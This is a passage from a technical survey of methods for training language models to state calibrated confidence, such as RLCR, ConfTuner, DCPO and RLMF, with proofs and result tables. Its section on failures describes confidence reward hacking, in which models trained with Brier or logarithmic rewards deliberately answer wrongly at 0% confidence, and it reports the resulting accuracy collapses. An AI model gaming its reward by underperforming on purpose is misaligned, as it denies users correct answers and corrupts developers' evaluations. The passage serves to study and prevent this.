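- wrong answer: −∫₀^q 2(1 − t) · t/(1 − t) dt = −∫₀^q 2t dt = −q²

These are exactly the RLCR rewards. RLCR therefore trains a model on every error penalty at once, with the most weight on the mild ones. This weighting also cancels the factor 1/(1 − t), so the penalty stays bounded. If every threshold has equal weight, the same calculation gives the Behavioral Alignment Score, which has no lower limit for a confident error.

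Damani and colleagues also trained a model that earned half a point for abstaining. With this single threshold, the reward trained the model to judge whether its chance of being right was above or below one half, but not to distinguish 60% from 95%. When they then told it always to answer and to state a confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31, only slightly better than the 0.37 of the correctness-only model.

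In their work on *behaviourally calibrated* reinforcement learning, Wu and colleagues first tried to train with a threshold stated in each prompt. When that failed, they arrived at the RLCR reward through this averaging. With the averaged reward, the model doesn't need to be given the threshold. It states a confidence, which a program compares with the user's threshold, so one model can serve both a student who wants a best guess and a hospital that wants near-certainty.

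Qwen3-4B, a small model, was trained on mathematics and tested on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. The expected calibration error (ECE) is a smoothed version that doesn't depend on bins.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before this training | 29.1% | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Correctness-only reward | 36.1% | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Averaged threshold reward | 39.5% | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
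| Critic's prediction | 38.7% | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5, asked for its confidence | 68.0% | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.21 |

The small model became much better than GPT-5 at recognising its own errors, although GPT-5, a 2025 model, could solve far more of the problems. GPT-5 would have had a Brier score of 0.22 if it had always given its overall accuracy as its confidence, so its actual confidences were hardly more useful than that. The comparison favours the small model, which had trained on similar problems with this reward, while GPT-5 was only prompted. But it shows that a model can be good at judging its answers without being good at the task.

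The *critic* in the table is the extra network that the PPO algorithm trains to predict rewards. Under a correctness-only reward, its prediction estimates the chance that the answer is right, and on these problems it was better calibrated than the stated confidence. However, users don't normally see this prediction, and it transferred badly. On SimpleQA, the critic's ECE was 0.67, while the model trained to state its confidence had an ECE of 0.46, down from 0.82 before training. That model answered only 6% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, so it was still very overconfident, much as the RLCR model had been.

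Wu and colleagues show that any weighting that covers all thresholds produces a proper scoring rule, so the designer can use the weights to choose which users matter most. When they gave more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, they got a version of the logarithmic score. The model trained with this reward was better at removing errors across the range of thresholds but worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.85).

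### Training the confidence and leaving the answer alone

RLCR trains the answer and the confidence together. Developers who are satisfied with a model's answers can train only the confidence. This also prevents the model from earning reward by deliberately answering wrongly.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning and the logarithmic score to train Llama 3 8B to state its confidence. The model first answered a trivia question. The training program then treated the answer as part of the prompt, had the model state a confidence from 0 to 10, and updated the model only on that number. The reward was ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence converted to a probability and kept slightly away from 0 and 1 to avoid infinite penalties.

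Li and colleagues' ConfTuner doesn't use reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, a program checks it, and the program then reads the probability that the model gives to each possible confidence from 0 to 100. The loss is the average Brier score over all of them:

loss = Σ πᵢ · (a − i/100)²

Here πᵢ is the probability that the model writes the number i. Suppose an answer is wrong and the model was 70% likely to write "90" and 30% likely to write "50". The loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.64, and training shifts probability from 90 towards lower numbers. Over many answers, the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number nearest to its true chance of being right. Reinforcement learning would score only the confidence it samples, whereas ConfTuner's loss scores all 101 numbers for each answer. ConfTuner needed only 2,000 training questions and four minutes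 on four graphics processors, while Rewarding Doubt took seven days on one.

The table compares each model before and after training. ConfTuner's figures are for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method and test | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding Doubt, trivia (training task) | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Rewarding Doubt, medical questions | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
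| Rewarding Doubt, everyday knowledge | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| ConfTuner, HotpotQA (training task) | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| ConfTuner, trivia | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| ConfTuner, school mathematics | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| ConfTuner, common misconceptions | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

Both methods nearly eliminated calibration error on the training task, but the improvement on other tests was smaller and less consistent, as with RLCR. Results also varied by model. ConfTuner lowered Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.63 to 0.42, and the smaller Qwen2.5-3B still had an error of 0.15 on trivia after training with Rewarding Doubt.

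A classifier reading Llama's internal activations had a slightly lower ECE on trivia than Rewarding Doubt (0.019 against 0.023) but a lower AUROC (0.82 against 0.86). The classifier did clearly worse on the unfamiliar tests, with an ECE of 0.21 on medical questions and 0.48 on everyday knowledge. Bani-Harouni and colleagues conclude that the model already had information about its likely errors and that training taught it to use this information when stating its confidence. ConfTuner's results suggest that some of this information is about the question rather than the model's own state. Li and colleagues trained Llama to state a confidence in answers written by GPT-4o. Llama's ECE across five tests was 0.10, against 0.16 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence.

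Training answers and confidence together may still have an advantage. Damani and colleagues took a model they had already trained for correctness alone and used the Brier score to train just its analysis and confidence. Its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.08, close to RLCR's, but its AUROC was only 0.53, compared with RLCR's 0.69. They suggest that a model that has already learned to be certain of everything is a poor starting point, or that learning to answer and learning to judge answers help each other. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

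### Confidence in steps, reasoning and several answers

If a reply has only one confidence score, the reader can't tell which part is doubtful. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to give a confidence for each step of a mathematical solution, although the training program could check only the final answer. To compute the reward, they combined the step confidences into one, either by multiplying them or by taking the lowest.

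Whether the reward uses the product or the minimum of the step confidences affects what the model learns. If a wrong solution has ten steps and the model states 80% for each, the product is 11%, which earns almost no penalty even though the model is fairly confident in every step. With the minimum, the model has to state 11% for at least one step to reach 11% overall, so the reward encourages it to identify the weak step. When GPT-5 judged the individual steps, AUROC was 0.62 before training, 0.74 after training with the product and 0.79 with the minimum. ECE for the steps was still 0.26 with the minimum.

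RL-ARC has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as a whole, r, as well as its confidence in the answer, q. It subtracts λ₁(q − r)² from the RLCR reward when the answer is right and λ₂r² when it is wrong, where λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalties. The reward for a right answer is therefore highest when the model states full confidence in both the answer and the reasoning, while a higher r lowers the reward for a wrong answer.

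On mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC had an ECE of 0.18, compared with 0.22 for Lee and Lee's RLCR model, and recovered most of the lost accuracy (56.5%). On unfamiliar sets, its ECE was 0.16, compared with 0.20. But the combined reward is no longer a proper scoring rule. The penalty for wrong answers lowers r, and the penalty for right answers then lowers q towards r. If both strengths were 0.5, a model with a 60% chance of being right would maximize its expected reward by stating about 54%. This bias would improve measured calibration wherever a model is still overconfident. It can't fully explain the improvement, because the penalty on wrong answers alone doesn't create the bias and gave an equally good ECE on unfamiliar sets (0.15).

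A model can also divide its confidence among several answers. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write three different answers in one reply, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the three confidences. If 1869 is correct, a reply of "1869, 60%; 1859, 30%; 1879, 10%" would receive a reward of 1 − (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.01)/3 = 0.91.

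On short descriptions of patients, for which several diagnoses can be acceptable, a single reply giving three answers contained 0.77 right answers on average and used 510 tokens. Three separate replies from a model trained with ordinary RLCR contained 0.65 right answers on average and used 1,378 tokens. Both models' confidence in their first answer was well calibrated (ECE 0.01 and 0.02), but the first answer in the set of three was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the ordinary RLCR model.

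The method worked less well on HotpotQA questions with deleted paragraphs, where the ECE for the first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for ordinary RLCR. Puri and colleagues found that the model tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%, although all three answers were wrong on more than 70% of the questions. Training didn't correct this, even though the reward penalised it. Reinforcement learning can favour a better response only if the model sometimes produces one, so a proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to state calibrated confidences.

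### Which conditions of human feedback these rewards meet

For questions with known answers, these rewards come close to meeting all five conditions for learning calibrated speech. A program checks whether each claim was true. It scores the exact confidence the model stated, so no one has to remember or interpret how sure the model sounded. Under RLCR, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.90 at 95% confidence and 0.36 at 60%. Training on the reward changes the model's parameters directly, and impressing an audience doesn't raise the reward.

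The remaining condition, that admitting ignorance is penalized less than an error, holds in an unusual way, because a wrong answer earns 0 if given with 0% confidence and less if given with any higher confidence. But a guess with an honest confidence of p earns p² on average, which is never less than 0, so the model has no reason to abstain. It learns to guess and state low confidence. Asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, the correctness-only model gave a wrong name with 100% confidence, and the RLCR model gave a different wrong name with 25%. The lower confidence helps readers only if they see it along with the name.

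People also judge a speaker's confidence by wording, which these rewards do not score. A reply that called 1869 "definitely" right would receive the same reward as one that called it "possibly" right if both stated 40%. Training on numbers can still affect wording. When Li and colleagues asked the ConfTuner model to express its uncertainty in prose and had GPT-4o convert the wording into percentages, the average ECE over five tests was 0.15, against 0.19 for the untrained model, and AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.68. However, the prompt explicitly asked for uncertainty, which users seldom do.

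## How confidence rewards fail

RLCR rewards a model both for answering correctly and for stating a calibrated confidence. The balance between the two rewards matters because a model can get a perfect calibration score without answering anything correctly.

### Answering wrongly on purpose

Suppose developers use the Brier score alone as the reward, keeping only the −(q − a)² part of the RLCR reward. If a model has a 60% chance of giving the right year for the Suez Canal and states 60% confidence, its expected reward is −0.24. If it instead answers "1066" and states 0% confidence, it earns 0, the highest possible reward, because the answer is wrong and the stated confidence is perfectly calibrated.

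Tan and colleagues use the term *confidence reward hacking* for cases where training makes a model more likely to give wrong answers with low confidence to questions it could have got right, because such answers are rewarded for being calibrated.

Adding a point for correctness prevents this only if the point outweighs the calibration score. If the Brier term counts double, an honest attempt with probability p of being right has an expected reward of

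p − 2p(1 − p) = 2p² − p

The expected reward is negative whenever p is below 0.5, so a deliberate error, which scores 0, gets a higher reward. If developers instead add the logarithmic score to the point for correctness, the expected reward is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative when p is below about 0.65.

| Chance of being right | RLCR | Doubled Brier term | Correctness plus logarithmic score |
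|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Deliberate error at 0% confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The doubled Brier term therefore works like an error penalty with a confidence threshold of 50%. That may suit a developer who wants the model to give up on doubtful questions, but one who wants its best attempt at every question may not notice the problem, because overall accuracy can rise during training while the model gives up on the hardest ones.

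### Conditions for a reward that cannot be exploited

Tan and colleagues describe a reward by two functions of the stated confidence, f(q) for a right answer and g(q) for a wrong one. They set three conditions:

1. **Interpretability.** Higher confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises the reward for a wrong one.
2. **Proper scoring.** The expected reward is highest when the model states its true chance of being right.
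3. **Best effort.** When the model states its confidence honestly, a better chance of being right never lowers its expected reward.

They prove that the second condition implies the first, so a designer only has to check the last two. With honest confidence, the expected reward is p · f(p) + (1 − p) · g(p). Under a proper score, its slope as p increases is f(p) − g(p), the difference between what a right and a wrong answer earn. Since f rises with confidence and g falls, this difference is smallest at zero confidence. Best effort therefore holds at every confidence level if, at 0% confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

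RLCR passes the test because right and wrong answers both earn 0 at 0% confidence. The Brier score alone and the doubled version both fail, because at that confidence a right answer earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. The logarithmic score fails at any weight because its penalty for a right answer grows without limit as confidence approaches 0. Developers can still use it if they set a minimum confidence and a small enough weight. A correctness-only reward passes a weaker version of the test, in which other confidences may earn as much as the honest one.

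Tan and colleagues prove that every reward meeting the weaker conditions is a weighted average, over all confidence thresholds, of the error penalties used to teach abstention, plus fixed amounts for right and wrong answers. The amount for right answers is at least as large as the amount for wrong ones.

### Reward hacking in practice

Damani and colleagues tried some exploitable rewards but, according to Tan and colleagues, did not show clear hacking on practical question sets. Tan and colleagues looked for such hacking in three small models, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B. In one of their question sets, HotpotQA-Modified, easy questions come with both of the paragraphs needed to answer them, medium questions with one, and hard questions with neither. The table shows Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy.

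| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Doubled Brier term | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Logarithmic score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled Brier term, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as expected from the 50% cut-off. The logarithmic score reduced accuracy more, which is consistent with its higher cut-off. When Tan and colleagues reduced its weight to about 0.19 and allowed no confidence below about 0.5%, accuracy on hard questions returned to 20.9%.

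When the models gave up on a question, they mostly did so openly, with answers such as "Unknown" at 0% confidence. On hard questions, Qwen3-4B abstained 53% of the time after training with the doubled Brier term, compared with 6% after correctness-only training. For Gemma, the figures were 67% and less than 1%.

The theory did not predict every result. On one set of mathematics problems, the doubled Brier term left Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy almost unchanged, even on the hardest third, where it got only 32% right. On the harder DeepMath-103K set, the same reward reduced the model's accuracy to almost zero, including on easier problems it would otherwise have got right about half the time. Qwen3-4B showed no hacking on that set, and Gemma resisted the logarithmic reward on HotpotQA-Modified. One possible reason is that a model that rarely gives up may never learn that giving up earns more reward.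 Tan and colleagues leave the question open.

### Rewards that lean towards too much or too little confidence

Two rewards can both make honest confidence the best choice and still lead to different mistakes, because training usually stops short of the best policy. One reward may penalize overconfidence more, while the other penalizes underconfidence more.

The table compares several rewards, including two families that Tan and colleagues designed, each with a number that sets how far it leans. The Behavioral Alignment Score averages over users with different confidence thresholds. The middle columns give the calculated loss in expected reward when an answer has a 70% chance of being right but the model states 90% or 50%. The last two columns show results for Qwen2.5-3B after training on the easier set of mathematics problems. A negative bias means overconfidence.

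| Reward | Loss for stating 90% | Loss for stating 50% | Measured bias | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 0 | 0 | −0.317 | 0.317 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.004 | 0.006 | −0.183 | 0.183 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.056 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 | −0.024 | 0.024 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.081 | 0.049 | +0.042 | 0.044 |
| Behavioral Alignment Score | 0.130 | 0.047 | −0.005 | 0.047 |

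The two rewards numbered 4 favor opposite errors, and they produced opposite biases of about four percentage points each. The larger biases at the top of the table probably have another cause. Overconfidence-1000 penalizes both overconfidence and underconfidence so lightly that it does little to correct a model that starts out overconfident. The Behavioral Alignment Score penalizes overconfidence most, yet the model trained with it was not underconfident on average.

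A small average bias can also hide large errors. RLCR's model was underconfident by 9 points on the easiest third of the problems and by 3 points on the middle third. Since it was overconfident by 2 points overall, it must have been overconfident by nearly 20 points on the hardest third.

Severe penalties for overconfidence can slow learning. On the easier problems in DeepMath-103K, the model trained with the Behavioral Alignment Score got 33% right, compared with 51% for RLCR and 53% for the correctness-only reward. The Behavioral Alignment Score meets all three conditions, so the model gains nothing from deliberate errors. Tan and colleagues suggest that when an overconfident model begins training, a severe penalty favours its low-confidence replies, which are less often right, so the model has fewer right answers to learn from.

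RLCR gives a model little incentive to attempt very hard questions, because a model that has probability p of answering correctly, and reports p as its confidence, earns an average reward of only p². Before training, Qwen3-4B abstained on 27% of the hard HotpotQA-Modified questions. Correctness-only training cut this to 6%, while RLCR left it at 25%. The RLCR model also got slightly fewer of these questions right (19% against 21%).

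### When the training method distorts a sound reward

In some of Tan and colleagues' runs, Qwen2.5-3B's average confidence settled at about 10% and stayed there for hundreds of steps while its accuracy improved. In one example, the model had to name the company that produced the television series *The Grand Tour*, using a text that contained the answer. It answered correctly and wrote that the answer came directly from the source, but gave a confidence of 10. It had probably confused the 0 to 100 scale with a 0 to 10 scale. Training reinforced the mistake because low confidence scores had received higher rewards than overconfident ones. Most of the repeated runs did not have this problem.

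GRPO introduces a more systematic fault by dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) showed in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that this step makes models overconfident about events that depend on chance.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a model predicts 70% twice and 80% twice. The reward is the logarithmic score, with its sign reversed so that higher is better. The table shows the advantage of the overconfident predictions.

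| Outcome | Probability | Advantage of "80%", undivided | Advantage of "80%", divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 70% | +0.07 | +1 |
| It does not happen | 30% | −0.20 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.01 | +0.40 |

Without the division, the overconfident prediction of 80% loses more when wrong than it gains when right, so on average the update favours 70%. The division makes the gain and the loss equal in size. Because the event usually happens, the update then favours 80%. It would also favour 90% over 80%, so confidence keeps rising.

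Bereket and Leskovec first ran tests on 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories, where each category had its own probability of a "yes". A very simple model trained with standard GRPO learned to state 1%, the lowest available probability, for every category below 50%, and 99%, the highest, for every category above it. They then trained Qwen3-4B on data from real gene-editing experiments to predict whether suppressing one gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in a cell.

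| Training method | Simulated data: ECE | Gene experiments: ECE | Gene experiments: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

Dropping the division fixes the fault, as does using PPO or RLOO, which compares each reply with the average of the others. The accuracy column counts a prediction as right if it falls on the correct side of 50%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the fault.

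In these experiments, every prediction in a group was scored against the same outcome. When a model answers factual questions, some replies in a group may be right and others wrong, which changes the calculation. But if all the replies give the same answer, they are all right or all wrong, and the same distortion can arise. Damani and colleagues left out the division, as did Tan and colleagues.

### Conflict between accuracy and calibration

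The accuracy and calibration parts of a confidence reward can also conflict during training. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, consider an overconfident model whose more confident replies are more often right. An update for accuracy makes right replies more likely, and because these tend to be confident, average confidence rises further. An update for calibration lowers accuracy, because it makes confident replies less likely and these tend to be right.

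Ma and colleagues prove that the two updates point in opposing directions under these conditions. However, they treat accuracy as fixed when calculating the calibration update. Raising accuracy also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy, so the two aims need not always conflict. A conflict during training also does not change which policy earns the most reward, so the result is compatible with the proof that RLCR favours the most probable answer.

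Their remedy, *Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization* (DCPO), gives the answer and the confidence separate rewards:

1. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence.
2. The reasoning and answer earn a correctness-only reward.
3. The confidence earns a reward for being close to a target, which mixes whether this reply was right with the share of right replies in the group.
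4. The training program computes a separate advantage for each part and applies it only to that part's tokens.

Training no longer encourages deliberate errors, because the confidence reward does not reinforce the answer's tokens. The answer and the stated confidence still come from the same network, so training one can indirectly affect the other.

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, with its long reasoning mode turned off, and tested it on five sets of competition problems. The last two columns give results for one of the hardest sets, the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

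| Training | Five sets: accuracy | ECE | AIME 2024: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only, asked for confidence | 57.4% | 0.37 | 40.0% | 0.52 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.14 | 32.8% | 0.22 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.13 | 41.6% | 0.19 |

RLCR's loss of seven points on AIME 2024 amounts to only about two of the exam's 30 problems. RLCR did better than the correctness-only model on three of the five sets and worse on both years of AIME, the hardest. It also lost accuracy on programming, where its score on one test fell from 32.0% to 26.7%, while DCPO scored 31.4%. These losses fit the earlier observation that RLCR gives little reward for progress on problems a model rarely solves. They also fit Damani and colleagues' finding of almost no loss on HotpotQA, where the model was right more than half the time.

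The best evidence for separating the rewards comes from testing DCPO without the separation. Its accuracy was 57.3% and its ECE 0.26, both clearly worse than with the separation. The comparison with RLCR is weaker evidence because the two methods also score confidence differently. The version of GRPO that Ma and colleagues describe divides by the standard deviation, which may have harmed their RLCR runs if they used it there too. They report that RLCR pushed confidences towards the extremes, which the division would tend to cause.

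DCPO's confidence reward uses the unsquared distance from the target, which is not a proper score, as Tan and colleagues point out. Suppose 60% of a group's replies are right, the two parts of the target count equally, and the model can't tell which replies are right. The target is then 0.8 for a right reply and 0.3 for a wrong one. The model minimises its average distance from the target by always stating 80% confidence, although its accuracy is only 60%. The measured calibration was good despite this flaw. Developers could avoid the flaw by using the Brier score for the confidence tokens, since separating them from the answer tokens already protects the answer.

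### Wrong grades and partly right answers

All these rewards depend on a program that decides whether an answer is right. If the program makes mistakes, a proper score trains the model to predict whether the program will accept its answer. Suppose the program's only mistake is to reject one right answer in ten. A model that is right 90% of the time then gets the highest average reward by stating 81% confidence, and it will look perfectly calibrated to evaluators who use the same program.

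Some of these mistakes are about wording. Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA training counted an answer as right only if it matched the key exactly. Such a grader would reject "17 November 1869" if the key was "1869", so a model might state low confidence because it was unsure of the expected format, even if it was sure of the date. Tan and colleagues even prompted two of their models to consider ambiguities in grading. They also tried to remove yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions from DeepMath-103K, because the question's format often didn't match the key's.

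If both paragraphs needed to answer a question are missing, "There is not enough information" may be a true and useful reply. The grader still marks it wrong because the answer key contains only the original answer. Under RLCR, a model that gives this reply with 100% confidence earns −1. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model should do so or offer a guess with very low confidence.

They also leave partial credit to future work, and simply replacing the outcome a with a fractional grade would undermine RLCR's guarantee. Suppose a grader gives half a point for saying that the Suez Canal opened "in the 1860s" and a full point for "1869". A model that is certain of the decade, gives the vague answer and states 50% confidence gets a reward of 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. If it names a year instead, with a 60% chance of being right, and states 60%, its expected reward is 0.36, although its expected grade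 is higher (0.6 against 0.5). The Brier term penalises the uncertainty of the specific answer, so the vague answer has the higher expected reward unless the model's chance of naming the right year exceeds about 71%. Halving the weight of the Brier term would lower that threshold to about 62%, but the specific answer has the higher expected grade at anything above 50%.

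## Matching words of doubt to the model's own confidence

The confidence rewards described so far need an answer key, and most of them score confidence stated in numbers rather than words. Other researchers try to match a model's wording to its intrinsic confidence, which they can estimate without knowing the right answer.

### Faithful replies and true replies

Suppose researchers ask two models the Suez question 20 times each. The first answers 1859 every time, while the second answers 1869 ten times and gives other years in the rest. Both state their answers without hedging. The first model's reply is wrong but faithful, because its certain wording matches its consistent answers. The second model's "1869" is right but unfaithful, because the model gives that year only half the time. A test of ordinary calibration would penalise the first reply and credit the second.

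*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, a 2024 paper by Yona, Aharoni and Geva, turned this idea into a score:

1. A judging model picks out each claim in a reply and rates its *decisiveness* from 0 to 1. This is the probability that a reader would give the claim, going by the wording alone.
2. The researchers draw 20 more replies to the same question. The intrinsic confidence in a claim is the share of these replies that don't contradict it.
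3. The faithfulness of the reply is 1 minus the average gap between decisiveness and intrinsic confidence.

The first model's reply scores 1 − |1 − 1| = 1, and the second's scores 1 − |1 − 0.5| = 0.5. The second model could have scored 1 by writing that there was an even chance the answer was 1869. Hedging too much lowers the score as much as hedging too little.

Yona and colleagues compare models by sorting the replies into ten bins by intrinsic confidence and giving each bin equal weight, so that a model can't score well just by rarely being unsure. They treat 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording doesn't depend on its confidence, which is correct if the model always sounds certain. But a model that said every answer was equally likely to be right or wrong would score about 0.75 on single-claim answers, because 0.5 is on average 0.25 away from confidences spread evenly between 0 and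 1. A score between 0.5 and 0.75 is therefore weak evidence that a model adjusts its wording from one answer to the next.

### What repeated samples miss

The estimate of intrinsic confidence depends on how researchers collect and compare the samples. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) counts a sample that doesn't mention a claim as half in agreement with it. If a reply adds that the canal is about 190 kilometres long, and none of the other 20 replies gives a length, the intrinsic confidence in that claim is 50%, even if the model would give the same length whenever asked. *MetaFaith* also collects its samples with beam search, which looks for the most probable texts instead of drawing them at random, so an unlikely answer can count as much as a likely one.

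Measured faithfulness depends on how intrinsic confidence is estimated. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applied three estimates to the same reasoning texts from seven models, and each gave different results for how faithful the models were. A model may therefore have no single level of confidence for its words to match. Liu and colleagues chose agreement among samples partly because other estimates had matched decisiveness poorly in early trials. That choice may make models look more faithful than another estimate would.

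The judge that rates decisiveness also makes mistakes. When Liu and colleagues applied the 2024 scoring method to 300 hedged answers, the correlation between its ratings and people's was only 0.21. A revised prompt with a newer judge raised it to 0.67.

### First measurements and better prompts

Yona and colleagues tested three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two sets of factual questions. Without special instructions, the models expressed no doubt, even when their repeated answers to a question disagreed, and scored between 0.52 and 0.57 for how well their wording matched their confidence. Telling them to hedge when unsure raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on questions about obscure people and works. Adding worked examples to the same instruction lowered Gemini Ultra's score to 0.53. The models hedged more when told to, but their hedges often didn't match their uncertainty.

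In 2025, Liu and colleagues extended the test to 16 models and ten question sets. Average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without instructions and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of five prompts for each question set. The stage of training made little difference. With the best prompts, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 scored 0.52 after fine-tuning on examples, 0.53 after preference training and 0.55 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Without those prompts, it scored 0.40, 0.40 and 0.38.

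Their own method, MetaFaith, has a language model write instructions based on human metacognition, such as telling the model that it is highly aware of its internal confidence. They report improvements in faithfulness of up to 61%, and human judges preferred the resulting answers to the originals 83% of the time. Reasoning models seem harder to improve. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* finds that prompts that helped ordinary models did not carry over to reasoning models, and that reasoning training alone did not make models more faithful. Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models state confidence that matches the facts better than ordinary models' does, so improving the match with the facts need not improve the match with the model's own confidence.

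### Training with metacognitive feedback

Some of the same researchers then turned from prompts to training. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, reward a model for stating its intrinsic confidence and strengthen that reward when the model also predicts how faithful it has been. The method, RLMF, works as follows:

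1. The model answers each training question 32 times and writes a confidence from 0 to 1 after every sentence.
2. A second model compares each sentence with sampled replies to estimate the intrinsic confidence.
3. A program gives each reply a combined reward for faithfulness, calibration against the facts, correctness and format.
4. The training program shows the model its own reply and asks how sure it is, from 0 to 1, that the stated confidences match its true ones. It compares this prediction with the share of sentences whose stated confidence was within 0.10 of the intrinsic confidence.
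5. If the reply's faithfulness was above the group average, the program multiplies that part of its advantage by 1 + Z, where Z is 1 minus the squared error of the prediction.

Suppose two replies are equally faithful, with every stated confidence close enough to count, and each has a faithfulness advantage of 0.6. The model predicts 0.9 for the first and 0.2 for the second, which gives Z values of 0.99 and 0.36. Multiplying each advantage by 1 + Z raises them to 1.19 and 0.82. Replies below the average keep their original advantage because it is negative, and multiplying it by 1 + Z would penalise a reply more when the model's prediction was more accurate.

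With c for the stated confidence, g for the intrinsic confidence and a for whether the answer is right, the reward for a one-sentence reply, apart from format, is

12 · [1 − (c − g)²] + [1 − (c − a)²] + a

The last two parts equal the RLCR reward plus a constant, so on average they reward an honest attempt by p² more than a deliberate error at 0% confidence, where p is the chance of being right. The faithfulness part could cancel this advantage. An invented answer that no other sample repeats has an intrinsic confidence near 0, which the model can easily state correctly. If the model usually misjudges its intrinsic confidence in a real answer by 0.2, it loses 12 × 0.2² = 0.48, which is more than p² whenever p is below 69%. The main experiments show no sign of this problem, since accuracy held steady or rose. But one variant of the method reached a faithfulness score of 0.83 while its accuracy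 fell to 22%, from 31% before training. Deliberate errors might explain that drop, but nobody has tested this.

Squaring the gap between c and g also matters. In an early trial, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.65 when trained with the squared gap and 0.57 with the unsquared gap, which was below the untrained model's 0.60. Bereket and Leskovec had found that GRPO's division by the standard deviation causes overconfidence, and dropping that division raised the score from 0.72 to 0.78 in another trial.

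### Turning the numbers into hedges

RLMF trains a model to express its confidence in numbers. To turn these into words, Liu and colleagues give each answer to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, along with 20 hedges whose human ratings are close to each sentence's confidence. Gemini chooses among the hedges and rewrites the answer in the style the user wants. Developers can change the style without retraining the original model, but that model has not learned to hedge in words.

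*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* describes an earlier method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), that does train the model to hedge by fine-tuning it on sentences with fixed openings. When Liu and colleagues applied FUT to Llama and asked who produced the film *Compliance*, one reply was "It is quite likely that the producer of 'Compliance' is unknown to me." The model had learned to add the opening even to an admission of ignorance. Three rewritten RLMF replies named three different producers, each with a strong hedge such as "I could easily be wrong".

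The table shows average faithfulness across ten question sets, using a revised score that no longer penalises models for never being very unsure.

| Model | Before | MetaFaith prompt | FUT | Standard RL | RLMF, numbers | RLMF, hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
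| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Even with a MetaFaith prompt, the much larger GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower, at 0.61 and 0.70. The rewriting lost almost nothing. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the hedges and judged them, but the scores were similar when other models did the rewriting.

The trained models seem to adjust the confidence they express to the answer. Their scores look less impressive next to the 0.75 that a model could get by calling everything a toss-up, but such a model would do well on answers of middling confidence and badly at both extremes. Liu and colleagues found RLMF about equally faithful at every level of confidence.

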